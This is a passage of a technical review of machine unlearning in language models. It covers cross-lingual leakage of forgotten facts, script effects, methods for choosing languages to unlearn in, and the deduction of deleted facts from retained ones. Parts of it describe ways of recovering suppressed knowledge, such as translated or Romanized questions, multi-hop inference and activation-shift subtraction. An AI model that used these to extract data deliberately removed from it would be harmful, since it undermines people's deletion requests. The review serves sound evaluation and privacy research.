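Which language leaks most depends on the unlearning method. Skow and colleagues looked for the language that leaked most in each of 70 models. For RMU it was Russian in 27 of them and English in 10. For SimNPO it was most often Kannada, but no language leaked most in more than five models. A developer could catch much of RMU's leakage by testing a few major languages, but that would be a poor check on SimNPO.

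### The same language in another script

Hindi speakers often type their language in Roman letters, so researchers can change the script of a question and nothing else. Skow and colleagues unlearned facts using Romanized Hindi questions, with the answers always in Devanagari, the standard Hindi script. For a question about which genre the invented author Kalkidan Abera mainly writes in, unlearning reduced the likelihood of the right answer from 0.538 to under 0.001 when the question was in Roman letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when it was in Devanagari.

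The right answer was the same string of characters both times, so the unlearning had stopped the model from producing that string after one spelling of the question but had not removed its ability to produce it.

Skow and colleagues found the same pattern across 16 runs, in both directions. When unlearning and testing used the same script, the log probability of the right answer fell 6.05 further for SimNPO and 8.26 further for RMU, which are factors of about 400 and 4,000 in probability. These factors overstate the practical difference, because the log probability can keep falling long after the answer has become very unlikely. For example, if an answer's probability starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.0001 in one script and 0.05 in the other, the log probabilities differ by 6.2, but few users would see the answer in either script.

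Romanization can also help forgetting spread. In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) translated TOFU into five languages, with Romanized versions of Hindi and Chinese. They unlearned 20 authors in English with their own method, UNLEARN, which finds and removes the directions in the model's parameters most specific to the forget material. Both Llama 3 and Aya-23 then passed TOFU's test of resemblance to a retain-only model when questioned in Romanized Hindi, but failed it in Devanagari.

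### How many languages the model learned the fact in

Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) report much less transfer in *Multilingual Amnesia* than the 82 percent that Skow and colleagues found for SimNPO. They trained Aya-Expanse, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, on TOFU in ten languages. They then unlearned two authors in one language at a time and compared the probability of the right answers before and after. The effect stayed mostly in the language of unlearning, with some spread between closely related or widely used languages such as English and French. The pattern was similar for GradDiff, a variant of GradDiff, and NPO, and the methods' results had correlations of 0.77 to 0.92 with each other.

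The disagreement most likely comes from how the models learned the facts. Aya-Expanse was trained on the answers in all ten languages. The models in the table above were trained on them in one language and could answer in the others only through transfer. Unlearning that weakens the facts in the training language plausibly weakens most of this transfer too, but Aya-Expanse learned the answers separately in each language, so they have no single source to weaken.

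Skow and colleagues' results support this explanation. In another set of runs, their models learned the facts in six languages, and the researchers unlearned them in only one, using SimNPO and the same stopping rule. The models kept between 72 and 88 percent of their access to the facts in the other five languages, averaged over the choice of language. In models that had learned the facts in one language, SimNPO left about 18 percent. Because the method was the same, the choice of unlearning algorithm probably explains little of the gap between the two studies.

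Real facts fall between these cases. A celebrity's biography appears on the web in dozens of languages, while a private person's address may appear in only one. Unlearning in English alone is therefore likely to leave more of the biography in the model than of the address.

An early study that used pretrained models provides weak evidence for the same conclusion. In *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, Choi, Min and Choo (2024) made BLOOM, a multilingual model, unlearn passages in English and found that it predicted the translations about as well as before. They measured memorization by the share of tokens the model predicted correctly. Before unlearning, however, the 3-billion-parameter version of BLOOM predicted 35.8 percent of the tokens in the English forget passages and 36.6 percent in passages outside the forget set, so it had probably not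 memorized the forget passages. Much of what the unlearning suppressed was the ordinary ability to predict English text, and one wouldn't expect that to affect Spanish or Chinese.

### Unlearning in a language other than the language of learning

A developer may not know which language a model learned a fact in, and may just unlearn it in English. In *Learn and Unlearn* (2024), Lu and Koehn trained a model on fake news in one language at a time. They found that the false claims spread to other languages, and concluded that standard unlearning methods did little to stop this. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues describe those methods as English-centric, which could explain much of the failure.

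Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, tested this by separately varying the language in which a model learned facts, unlearned them and was questioned about them. They used English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish versions of TOFU. The forget set covered two authors, and the main unlearning method was DPO with "I don't know" as the replacement answer. A separate model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's scores, out of 100, when it was questioned in the language in which it learned the facts.

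| Language of learning | Score before unlearning | Points lost after unlearning in that language | Points lost after unlearning in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 99 | 95 | 55 |
| German | 90 | 86 | 41 |
| Russian | 95 | 90 | 10 |
| Chinese | 82 | 77 | 0 |

In every case, unlearning worked well in the language in which the model had learned the facts. For a model that had learned in Turkish, unlearning in English removed over half of the Turkish score, though the model scored only 11 in English before unlearning. Unlearning in English had no measurable effect on facts learned in Chinese. Unlearning in Turkish had a smaller effect on a model that had learned in English, lowering its English score from 93 to 77.

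Xiang and colleagues conclude that both script and language family matter, and that forgetting tends to spread furthest from the languages the model saw most in its original training, English and Chinese. Their evidence is stronger for script. The model forgot far more in Turkish, which is unrelated to English but shares its alphabet, than in Russian, which is related to English but uses a different one. The evidence for family comes from comparing Russian with Chinese, where the differences are small and the margins of error nearly overlap.

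Shared names may explain the script effect. Turkish and German translations normally keep the English spelling of an invented author's name, whereas Russian and Chinese translations write it in their own characters. If the model learned to withhold answers whenever it saw certain names, unlearning would transfer better to languages that keep the English spelling. This would also fit the Hindi results, where unlearning in English transferred better to questions in Roman letters. Leaving the names in Roman letters in the Russian and Chinese questions would test this explanation.

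Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues found that similarity in sentence structure predicted transfer best among the language factors they examined. The two findings don't necessarily conflict. English and French share an alphabet, a language family and much of their grammar, and both have a large presence on the web. These influences are hard to separate with only five or ten languages.

### Understanding a question without being able to answer in its language

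Unlearning in English damaged Turkish answers even though the model could hardly answer in English. To explain this, Xiang and colleagues suggest that the model represents a question's meaning in much the same way in any language, and that the difficulty lies in putting the answer into words. They tested this by asking questions in one language and telling the model to answer in the language in which it had learned the facts. A model that had learned the facts in English scored 11 when both questions and answers were in German. When they told it to answer the German questions in English, its score rose by 61 points. The gains for Chinese, Russian and Turkish questions were 27 to 30 points. This agrees with the Tensor, where facts also carried over much better to questions in a new language than to answers in one.

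Language pairs that gained most from this instruction also tended to show more transfer of unlearning, with a moderate correlation of 0.50. This would be expected if unlearning in one language disturbs a representation that other languages also use.

Xiang and colleagues then compared the model's activations for the same question in different languages. After unlearning, the activations were about as similar as before in the early and middle layers and had changed mainly in the late layers, where the model prepares its output. By itself this is indirect evidence, because even unrelated questions have highly similar activations in these models.

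A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the knowledge survived. The researchers made another copy of the trained model unlearn different authors and recorded how this shifted its activations on English questions. Subtracting that shift from the activations of the model that had unlearned the original authors recovered about 50 percent of the forgotten knowledge in Qwen and 90 percent in Google's Gemma. The shift came from questions about other people, so it could not have supplied the missing facts, and random shifts of the same size recovered much less. The subtraction also worked in the other four languages, particularly Chinese. Xiang and colleagues tuned the strength of the subtraction on the forget questions, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to what an outsider would typically recover.

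The result suggests that unlearning adds a general signal to withhold answers, shared across languages. Judging by the Hindi example, some ways of writing a question may not trigger it.

### Low leakage and low knowledge

In one recent test, translating questions appeared to recover little of the unlearned information. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, translated 40 TOFU forget questions into seven languages and tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on them after unlearning with four methods. Only 33 of 1,116 answers (2.95 percent) shared enough words with the correct answers to count as leaks.

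The 3 percent leak rate is hard to interpret because Gupta and colleagues don't report how many of the translated questions the model could answer before unlearning. The model had learned the facts from the English TOFU, and other results suggest that it could answer few of them in other languages. Skow and colleagues used the same Llama model and found that, after it learned facts in one language, it had real access to them in only about 30 percent of languages. Xiang and colleagues' Qwen model, trained in English, scored between 10 and 15 in the other four languages before unlearning. If the same held here, unlearning would have reduced the rate from perhaps 10 or 15 percent to 3 percent, and much of the apparent success would be due to the model never having been able to answer the translated questions.

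The pattern of leaks fits that reading. The rate was 10 percent in German, 5 percent in Spanish and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. In Skow and colleagues' tests, German and Spanish were among the languages in which Llama gained the most knowledge from training in other languages. The German rate was also exactly 10 percent, or four questions out of 40, for all four methods, which suggests that the leaks depended more on the questions than on the unlearning. A model could reach the required overlap without remembering the fact if the answer was guessable or shared a name with the question.

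The test that Lizzo and Heck use has the opposite problem. It checks whether an unlearned model's answers are statistically distinguishable from a retain-only model's, and a p-value above 0.1 counts as successful forgetting. (Their text says the comparison is with the original model, but the original model's own p-values are practically zero, which makes sense only if the reference is a retain-only model.) On Llama 3, unlearning in English with NPO gave p-values of 0.029 in English and about 10⁻¹³ in Spanish, so it failed in both languages, though the English result was close to the threshold. UNLEARN passed in both, with 0.257 in English and 0.197 in Spanish.

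Lizzo and Heck conclude that most methods fail in languages other than the one used for unlearning. But in their tests with these multilingual models, every method except UNLEARN also failed in the language used for unlearning. A p-value doesn't show in which direction a model differs. A model that leaks everything and a model that answers in gibberish can both have p-values near zero, and GA had reduced the models' usefulness to zero.

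Another reason for caution is that Lizzo and Heck report nearly identical GradDiff scores for Mixtral and Aya-23. When unlearning and testing are both in Spanish, for example, each model has a usefulness score of 0.4914 and a forgetting score of about 3.6 × 10⁻²¹. Separate experiments are unlikely to agree so closely, so at least one set of scores may be a mistake.

Their finding about training in several languages is easier to believe because it agrees with other work. Unlearning in every language but one improved forgetting in the remaining language, whichever language they left out. They also found that removing the parameter directions shared by all the languages made the model forget in all of them, while removing the directions specific to one language mainly affected that language.

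### Damage that spreads when forgetting doesn't

Unlearning in one language can erase facts that the model should have kept in others. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), a model that had undergone unlearning in Arabic with NPO was asked about facts it should have kept. Its word overlap with the right answers was 0.596 in Arabic but averaged 0.030 in other languages. A developer who checked the retain set only in Arabic would have missed this loss. The paper also found that the strength of transfer depended heavily on the language of unlearning, and that transfer from one language to another did not predict transfer in the reverse direction.

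Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues found milder damage in their TOFU tests. The probability of answers about the other authors fell most in the language of unlearning. On ordinary web text, however, the damage was sometimes greatest in another language. For example, unlearning in Hindi raised the model's prediction error most in Farsi. A retain set in one language therefore protects the model mainly in that language, and tests of retained knowledge need to cover as many languages as tests of forgetting.

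### Choosing a few languages to unlearn in

To address incomplete transfer, Skow and colleagues tried unlearning in every language on the nine models that had learned facts in six languages. They compared this with unlearning in English only and in the best set of three languages, which they chose by testing the sets.

| Languages of unlearning | Answers that fully revealed the fact | Gibberish answers | Loss of probability on retained facts |
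|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% | 0.129 |
| Best three | 19.6% | 12.9% | 0.105 |
| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% | 0.130 |

Unlearning in all six languages left the fewest leaks, though 14 percent of answers still revealed the fact. It also produced more than five times as much gibberish as unlearning in English. It damaged retained facts more than unlearning in the best three languages did, but no more than unlearning in English alone, so the main drawback was the lower quality of the model's writing. It also requires translation, and that work grows with each language and each new deletion request.

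Skow and colleagues therefore propose COVER, a method for choosing a few languages from which forgetting would spread to the rest. It requires the original model and a set of harmless questions in all the languages, but no translations of the forget questions into the languages it leaves out. It is based on the idea that forgetting should transfer between two languages if the model represents the same question similarly in both.

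For languages s and t, let sim(i, j) be the similarity between the model's activations for question i in s and question j in t, averaged over its layers. The margin between the languages is

$$M_{s \to t} = \operatorname*{mean}_i \left[ \text{sim}(i,i) - \max_{j \neq i} \text{sim}(i,j) \right]$$

This measures how much closer a question is to its own translation than to the most similar other question. If the similarities are 0.90 and 0.75, that question contributes 0.15. Subtracting the second similarity matters because activations for unrelated questions also tend to be similar.

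A set S of languages then gets a score for how well it covers the set T of languages left out:

$$F(S) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \max_{s \in S} M_{s \to t}$$

Each left-out language's score is its highest margin with any language in S. If Italian has a margin of 0.15 with Spanish and 0.05 with Japanese, choosing both gives Italian a score of 0.15, and adding Portuguese would raise that score only if its margin with Italian were above 0.15. This favors sets whose members cover different languages. The full version of COVER also uses features such as the worst-covered language, and learns how to weigh them from earlier unlearning runs.

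Skow and colleagues' results on Llama support choosing the languages as a set. When they unlearned together in English, Spanish and Chinese, the three languages that worked best individually, the model still fully revealed the fact in 32.4 percent of its answers. The rate was 28.5 percent for three arbitrary sets and 25.7 percent for COVER's choice of English, Arabic and Japanese. These figures average over all six languages, including the three used for unlearning.

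On two new forget sets from TOFU, COVER left between 7.8 and 27.3 percent less residual access in the held-out languages, in relative terms, than the average of all 20 possible sets of three languages. The gain was largest on Aya, where 28.5 percent of the original access remained with COVER and 39.2 percent with an average set. It was smallest on Llama, where the figures were 44.9 and 48.7 percent. The gain on Llama also varied so much between training runs that COVER probably did worse than an average set in some of them. Reusing the set that had worked best on an earlier request gave about three times as large a gain on Llama as COVER did.

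The learned weights made little difference in most of these tests. On Aya and Qwen, the full version of COVER chose the same languages as the simple score F. The weights mattered more on a set of documents from the second benchmark, where COVER cut residual access by 21.3 percent, compared with 3.9 percent for F.

COVER's gains were smaller on real news articles with human translations into eight languages. When prompts began at the start of an article, it reduced residual access by 6.1 percent on Aya and 2.6 percent on Qwen. For passages from the middle of an article, the reductions were 2.0 and 0.9 percent. Word overlap between both models' answers about retained material and the correct text also fell slightly.

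## Can a forgotten fact be worked out from what the model still knows?

Someone can also work out a forgotten fact by asking the model for other facts and combining them, as with the two clock times that give Challenger's 73 seconds by subtraction. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) formally defined this problem and introduced the first test for it.

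In their example, which uses invented people, a developer makes a model forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model still knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier, so anyone who gets it to state those two facts can conclude that Wyatt is Camila's child.

### When a fact counts as deeply unlearned

Wu and colleagues write each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Camila, child, Wyatt). Logical rules connect the facts. The rule at work here is

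$$(X, \text{husband}, Z) \wedge (Y, \text{father}, Z) \rightarrow (X, \text{child}, Y)$$

Substituting Camila for X, Wyatt for Y and Xavier for Z gives the forgotten fact. The rule has exceptions in real families, since Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage, but the definitions assume the rules always hold.

Let K be the set of facts the model knew before unlearning, and R the set of rules. The *deductive closure* Ω(K, R) contains K and everything that follows from it by applying the rules as often as one likes. If U is the set of facts that unlearning removed, the model has *deeply unlearned* a target fact k when

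$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R)$$

In words, k does not follow from the remaining facts. If the model has lost k itself but k still follows from them, the unlearning was only superficial.

Removing every fact would satisfy this condition, so Wu and colleagues also define a *minimal deep unlearning set*. Removing the whole set blocks the deduction, but removing only part of it does not. The example has two such sets, one with the child and husband facts and the other with the child and father facts.

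Two scores compare what a method removed with these sets. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share:

$$\text{Recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}$$

Accuracy is the share of all the facts outside that minimal set that the model still knows:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{|(K \setminus U^*) \setminus U|}{|K \setminus U^*|}$$

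| Facts removed | Does the target still follow? | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child only | Yes | 1/2 | 1 |
| Child and father | No | 1 | 1 |
| Child, father and husband | No | 1 | 0 |

Recall measures how close a method comes to blocking the deduction, but any recall below 1 means that the target still follows from the remaining facts. Any set of removals that blocks the deduction contains a whole minimal set, so its recall is 1. One can find that minimal set by putting facts back until restoring another would make the target deducible again. If a minimal set has ten facts and a method removes nine of them, recall is 0.9, but a patient questioner can still deduce the target, so the method gives little protection.

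Finding the best minimal set can take impractically long when there are many facts, so Wu and colleagues use a random search. The search lists every way to deduce the target and, for each one that has no premise in the set yet, adds one of its premises at random. It then repeats this for each added fact. Afterwards, it puts back each fact that can be restored without allowing the original target to be deduced. Different random choices produce different minimal sets, between 6 and 17 of them for more than half of the facts in their data. The search may miss some sets, which can make the reported recall too low but never too high, because recall takes the highest share across the sets.

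### One hundred invented relatives

Wu and colleagues found real knowledge bases too incomplete for this test. For example, some recorded that one country borders another but not the reverse. They therefore built EDU-RELAT, a network of 100 fictional people over four generations, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts (birth years, birthplaces and jobs) and 48 rules about families. They trained four models on all the facts, then had each model unlearn one family fact at a time, for 55 facts in total.

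The study compared GA and NPO with two other methods. The task vector method trains a copy of the model heavily on the target fact, then subtracts the change from the original model's parameters. Who's Harry Potter trains the same kind of copy but uses it to lower the probability of the tokens that the copy favors. Each method has a setting that controls how aggressively it unlearns, and the table gives the accuracy that remained once recall had reached at least 0.8.

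| Model | GA | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama2-7b | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

No method reached 0.8 on both scores. Even the best result, 0.77, means losing about 160 of the 700 facts to remove one, although a minimal set can contain more than ten facts.

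None of these methods trained on the supporting facts, so any they removed were lost as a side effect that happened to help block the deduction. The losses were concentrated among family facts. When GA reached a recall of 0.8 on the Llama models, they kept more than 80 percent of the biographical facts but only about 60 percent of the family relationships. GA had blocked the deduction by making the models worse at family relationships in general.

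GA and NPO did better on the two larger models. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models better capture how facts connect, so forgetting one fact affects the others that imply it. Four models are too few to separate the effect of size from the effects of age and training data. The task vector method also doesn't fit the trend on the reverse measure, recall at an accuracy of at least 0.8, where it scored 0.61 and 0.49 on the small models and 0.58 and 0.48 on the large ones.

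As printed, two of the ten rules for deducing that someone is a person's child would count a son-in-law or daughter-in-law as a child. If this is more than a misprint, the test requires methods to guard against some false deductions.

### Real facts and newer models

EDU-RELAT assumes that someone collects the premises and applies strict rules to them, but with real facts the evidence is often weaker. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Do LLMs Really Forget? Evaluating Unlearning with Knowledge Correlation and Confidence Awareness*, a separate work from the paper by Reisizadeh and colleagues with the same main title. They used YAGO3-10, a large database built from Wikipedia and similar sources, and took 200 facts from it that each of two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, already knew.

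After unlearning, researchers asked the model about facts linked to the target, offering the answers "Yes", "No" and "Unknown". They kept each fact that the model confirmed with enough confidence, then asked about facts linked to it, up to three steps from the target. OpenAI's o4-mini used the collected facts and their confidence levels to rate support for the target from 0 to 5. The final score is the average relative fall in that rating, so 1 means that no support remains and 0 means that support did not fall on average.

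NPO on Llama scored 0.69 on the target fact alone and 0.59 with the related facts. A version of GradDiff on Qwen scored 0.70 and 0.53. Both models still gave the same answer as before to at least 84 percent of the neighboring questions, so the unlearning was fairly precise.

Wei and colleagues report that including related facts lowered the score by more than 30 percent in over half of their 40 comparisons. Many of those scores were already close to zero, such as one that fell from 0.027 to 0.007. In the 12 comparisons where the score for the target alone was at least 0.5, including related facts lowered it by 2 to 31 percent. Related facts restored some of the lost knowledge in all 12, though usually much less than one would expect from the 30 percent figure.

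One of their examples shows how loose the inference can be. The target was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building in Toronto. After unlearning, the model was unsure of this but still confirmed that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties, and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the target from these two facts, which make it likely but don't prove it, since an owner of many buildings employs many architects. Such scores measure how well the target can be guessed from the model's remaining knowledge. One could test how much the guess depends on the target being true by asking the judge to rate false targets on equally suggestive evidence. The judge's ratings agreed well with those of three PhD students on 50 sets of facts, so the looseness isn't unique to the judge.

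Other researchers have asked single questions that require the model to do the whole inference itself. SUITE's indirect questions do this on a small scale. In *Breaking Chains*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) had models forget single facts, such as who runs Tesla, and then asked questions that depend on them, such as where Tesla's chief executive was born. The forgotten fact is an intermediate step in these inferences, whereas in Wu and colleagues' example it is the conclusion.

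Accuracy here is how often the correct answer was the model's top prediction. After NPO with training on a retain set, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still got 66.8 percent of the forgotten single facts right, down from 99.2 percent, and 90.0 percent of the chained questions that depend on them, down from 98.1 percent. Since it still knew two-thirds of the single facts, it isn't surprising that it could answer most of the chained questions. More surprisingly, Phi-3.5-Mini got only 36.6 percent of the single facts right, but its score on the dependent questions rose from 81.4 to 88.5 percent. This is probably because of the retain training, which also raised its score on unaffected chained questions.

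The same Phi model gives a different result when it has to write its answers. The written answers' word overlap with the correct ones fell from 52.6 to 26.9 percent on the dependent questions and almost as much, from 53.8 to 31.9 percent, on chains that should have stayed intact. Neither measure shows forgetting that spread specifically from a fact to the questions that depend on it. A model may also have learned some of those answers directly, for example from a news story about the Tesla chief executive's childhood, so it can answer without the forgotten fact.

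Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, trained only on direct questions and tested on questions that take two or three steps to reach a related fact. Their score rises with forgetting, up to 1. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NPO raised the score from 0.07 to 0.64 on direct questions and about half as much, from 0.11 to 0.41, on multi-step ones.

The paper's own method, NEDS, scored 1.00 on both kinds of question. It adds a term to NPO that preserves the model's answers about ten related facts. It is odd that a method designed to protect nearby knowledge also removed every multi-step route to the forgotten fact. The test would not have detected damage to nearby facts, because its questions about knowledge to keep cover only facts more than three steps from the forgotten answer. The score for kept knowledge also rose after NPO, from 0.73 to 0.94, which is hard to explain as an effect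 of unlearning.

In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (August 2026) tested whether the kind of reasoning matters. They tried six unlearning methods on three models, using a benchmark of direct questions and six kinds of multi-step question. The table shows the percentage of the original model's accuracy that unlearning removed, for three of the methods and three of the kinds of reasoning. Chain questions ask, for example, which continent a person's country of citizenship is in. Elimination questions rule out all the possible answers but one. Backward questions require inferring that a premise is false because its consequence is false.

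| Model and method | Direct | Chain | Elimination | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GA | 72.0 | 82.8 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 81.3 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, GA | 17.6 | 34.1 | 17.6 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, NPO | 58.9 | 65.9 | 15.9 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, RMU | 50.7 | 49.4 | 29.5 | 33.6 |

Chain questions, the usual kind in earlier tests, were not consistently harder to forget. In eight of the 18 combinations of model and method, unlearning removed more of the accuracy on chain questions than on direct ones. The pattern was clearer for elimination questions, where GA, NPO and the task vector method removed less of the accuracy than on direct questions in eight of nine cases and the same amount in the ninth.

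The questions may explain part of that pattern. Qian and colleagues build each elimination question from a relation with at least three correct values, naming some and asking for another. Even a model that had never learned the fact could use the named values as clues, which the direct question doesn't give. The chain questions have a similar weakness, because many people could guess the answer "Europe" from the name Louis Joseph. Without scores from a retain-only model, one can't tell how much of the remaining accuracy comes from memory.

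Some of the scores are negative, meaning that accuracy improved after unlearning. In the most extreme case, a method that shifts the model's attention away from forget material raised Llama's accuracy on questions about applying a general rule by 54.8 percent of its original value. Since accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, the original model must have answered at most 65 percent of these questions correctly. Scores that divide by such a low starting accuracy are noisy, so the differences between kinds of reasoning are more trustworthy where they recur across models.

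Together, these studies change Wu and colleagues' account in one respect, because they show that larger and newer models are not reliably better at forgetting a fact's connections. Qian and colleagues found that NPO removed 60.6 percent of the accuracy on chain questions for Llama-3.1-8B, 25.3 percent for Qwen3-14B and 65.9 percent for Qwen3-32B. But for Qwen3-14B, NPO also removed only 28.4 percent of the accuracy on direct questions, so the strength of the unlearning explains much of the difference.

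### Cutting every path to the fact

If a model can deduce the target fact from supporting facts, a developer could add those facts to the forget set, but identifying them is difficult. Deep unlearning has to trace a conclusion back to every set of premises that could produce it, whereas multi-hop editing, the older practice of changing a fact and checking what depends on it, starts from a premise and follows its consequences.

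In the Harry Potter novels, Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. A model that has forgotten this can still work it out if it knows who their parents are. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, September 2026) uses this as its running example and presents a method for the problem called DUMIC, short for Deep Unlearning via Minimum Inferential Cuts.

The search starts with one of the two entities in the target fact, say Ron. DUMIC asks the model for facts about Ron and collects the names in its answer. It also uses the Jacobian lens, a decoding tool, to read names from the model's middle layers that the answer left out. For each name, it asks the model whether and how that person or thing is connected to Ron. Every confirmed connection extends a path, and the search continues from the new name until the path reaches Ginny or a length limit. To save time, the last step checks only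 for a direct connection to Ginny.

Many such paths connect two names without supporting the target. For example, the fact that Ron and Ginny both attend Hogwarts doesn't show that they are siblings. In the pruning step, a separate language model reads each path and judges whether its facts, taken alone, support the target. DUMIC then uses multiple-choice questions to check that the model being unlearned knows each fact on the remaining paths. The options include "Unknown", and the researchers adjust the model's confidence scores to match how often its answers are correct.

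The last step chooses which facts to remove. Suppose the surviving paths use these five facts, with made-up confidence scores.

| Supporting fact | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Arthur is Ron's father | 0.95 |
| Arthur is Ginny's father | 0.80 |
| Molly is Ron's mother | 0.75 |
| Molly is Ginny's mother | 0.85 |
| Arthur and Molly are married | 0.90 |

DUMIC treats a fact's confidence as the cost of removing it, on the assumption that facts the model is surer of are more worth keeping. One might simply take the cheapest fact on each parent's path, Arthur as Ginny's father and Molly as Ron's mother, for a total of 1.55. But that leaves a longer path, from Ron to his father Arthur, to Arthur's wife Molly, to her daughter Ginny. The cheapest choice that blocks all the paths is to remove both facts about Ginny's parents, at a cost of 1.65. Computer scientists call this a *minimum cut*, and standard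 algorithms find it quickly. In symbols, with 𝒦 for the collection of all cuts and c(t) for the confidence in fact t,

$$C^* \in \arg\min_{C \in \mathcal{K}} \sum_{t \in C} c(t)$$

DUMIC puts the cut facts and the target into one forget set, and any ordinary unlearning method can then train on it.

Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, with 100 target facts from the Harry Potter books for each model. They built a separate graph of facts from the text of the novels to check the results, so that the test would include paths the search had missed. A path scores 1 if the model now fails a question about any fact on it. Otherwise, its score is the relative fall in confidence for the path's weakest fact:

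$$s(P) = 1 - \frac{\min_{t \in P} C_{\text{after}}(t)}{\min_{t \in P} C_{\text{before}}(t)}$$

The forgetting score is the average over paths and then over targets. The retention score is the share of answers about nearby facts, excluding the supporting facts, that stayed the same. The next table compares three forget sets: the targets alone, the targets plus all the supporting facts the search found, and the targets plus only the cut facts. Each cell gives the forgetting score, then the retention score.

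| Model and method | Targets only | All supporting facts | Minimum cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, GA | 0.80 / 0.89 | 0.96 / 0.71 | 0.93 / 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, NPO with retain training | 0.56 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.89 |
| Gemma4-31B, GA | 0.55 / 0.89 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| Gemma4-31B, NPO with retain training | 0.39 / 0.93 | 1.00 / 0.20 | 0.58 / 0.84 |

Removing all the supporting facts badly damaged Gemma. After GA, the model kept none of its answers about nearby facts and failed every problem on a general reasoning test. Removing the minimum cut avoided this and gave a higher forgetting score than removing only the targets, for all five methods on both models. It limited damage least on Qwen with GA, where it did only slightly better than removing all the supporting facts.

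GA on Qwen scored 0.80 before DUMIC added any supporting facts. The 100 targets were those with the most supporting paths, so some of them probably support one another. Removing all of them would then break many paths and make targets-only unlearning look better than it would for a single request.

Part of the improvement came from having more training examples. DUMIC's forget set for Qwen had 236 examples, compared with 100 for the targets alone. When Wang and colleagues expanded the targets-only set to 236, GA's forgetting score rose from 0.80 to 0.87, reducing DUMIC's advantage from 0.13 to 0.06. Across the five methods, the larger set accounted for between a third and three-quarters of the original gain. The rest came from choosing supporting facts, and the retention score was lower in every case.

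All of this depends on finding the paths. The search found at least one valid path for 96 percent of the targets on Qwen and 93 percent on Gemma, but that doesn't show that it found every path. It kept 2,618 paths for Qwen and 1,376 for Gemma, while a search of the graph built from the novels gave 3,197 and 2,794. The lower share on Gemma may be one reason for its lower forgetting scores. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of targets on Qwen from 50 to 200, the average forgetting score fell from 0.99 to 0.73, which they attribute partly to paths the search missed. The Harry Potter novels also make the search easier, because their family trees are short and well documented.

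Each supporting fact that DUMIC adds must stay forgotten however someone asks about it, but DUMIC relies on ordinary unlearning methods, whose effects often stay tied to particular wordings. Wang and colleagues trained on sentences and tested with multiple-choice questions, so their scores measure some transfer between formats. However, they count a path as broken if the model gets one of its facts wrong in the multiple-choice format, and another wording could restore the path.

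### Should a deducible fact count as remembered?

Under the retain-only standard, much of what these tests record is not a failure. Suppose a developer retrains a model from scratch without the sentence about Camila's child but with the facts about her husband and Wyatt's father. Anyone can still ask the new model for those two facts and deduce that Wyatt is Camila's child. Unlearning is meant to imitate retraining, so an unlearned model that allows the same deduction meets the standard.

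Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, turn a version of this view into a principle. They would remove only the *marginal* information, meaning what the forget data add beyond the retained data. Their training objective is

$$(1-\lambda)\,C(Y;S) + \lambda\, I(S';Z)$$

Here C(Y;S) is a cost that rises as the model's output S becomes less useful for its task Y. The label Z marks whether the data came from the retain set alone or from the retain and forget sets together, and I(S′;Z) is the information about that label in the outputs an auditor would examine. If I(S′;Z) is zero, the auditor can't tell from the outputs whether the forget data were included. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. In the family example, the other two facts and the rule already imply the sentence about Camila's child, so that sentence adds no further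 information to remove. The experiments used tabular data and images rather than language models, so they support the principle only in simpler settings.

However, a language model doesn't automatically draw every conclusion that follows from what it knows. A retrained model might state both premises and still fail when asked directly who Camila's child is. If the unlearned model answers correctly and the retrained one doesn't, the unlearned model has kept something from the deleted sentence, and it fails even by the retain-only standard. EDU-RELAT would make this easy to test because its facts are invented. One could train a model on the other 699 facts and ask it the target question. Recall and accuracy don't include this comparison, so they can't distinguish a fact the model remembers from one that can be worked out from the remaining facts.

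Under the no-reveal standard, unlearning fails if a user can get the fact from the model, directly or indirectly. A person who asked for her child's name to be removed is no better off if a user has to ask two questions to get the name. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper and colleagues put "gold standard" in quotation marks when describing retraining, for a related reason. Retraining deals only with information that developers can observe in the training data, and offers no guarantee about what the model can infer from the rest.

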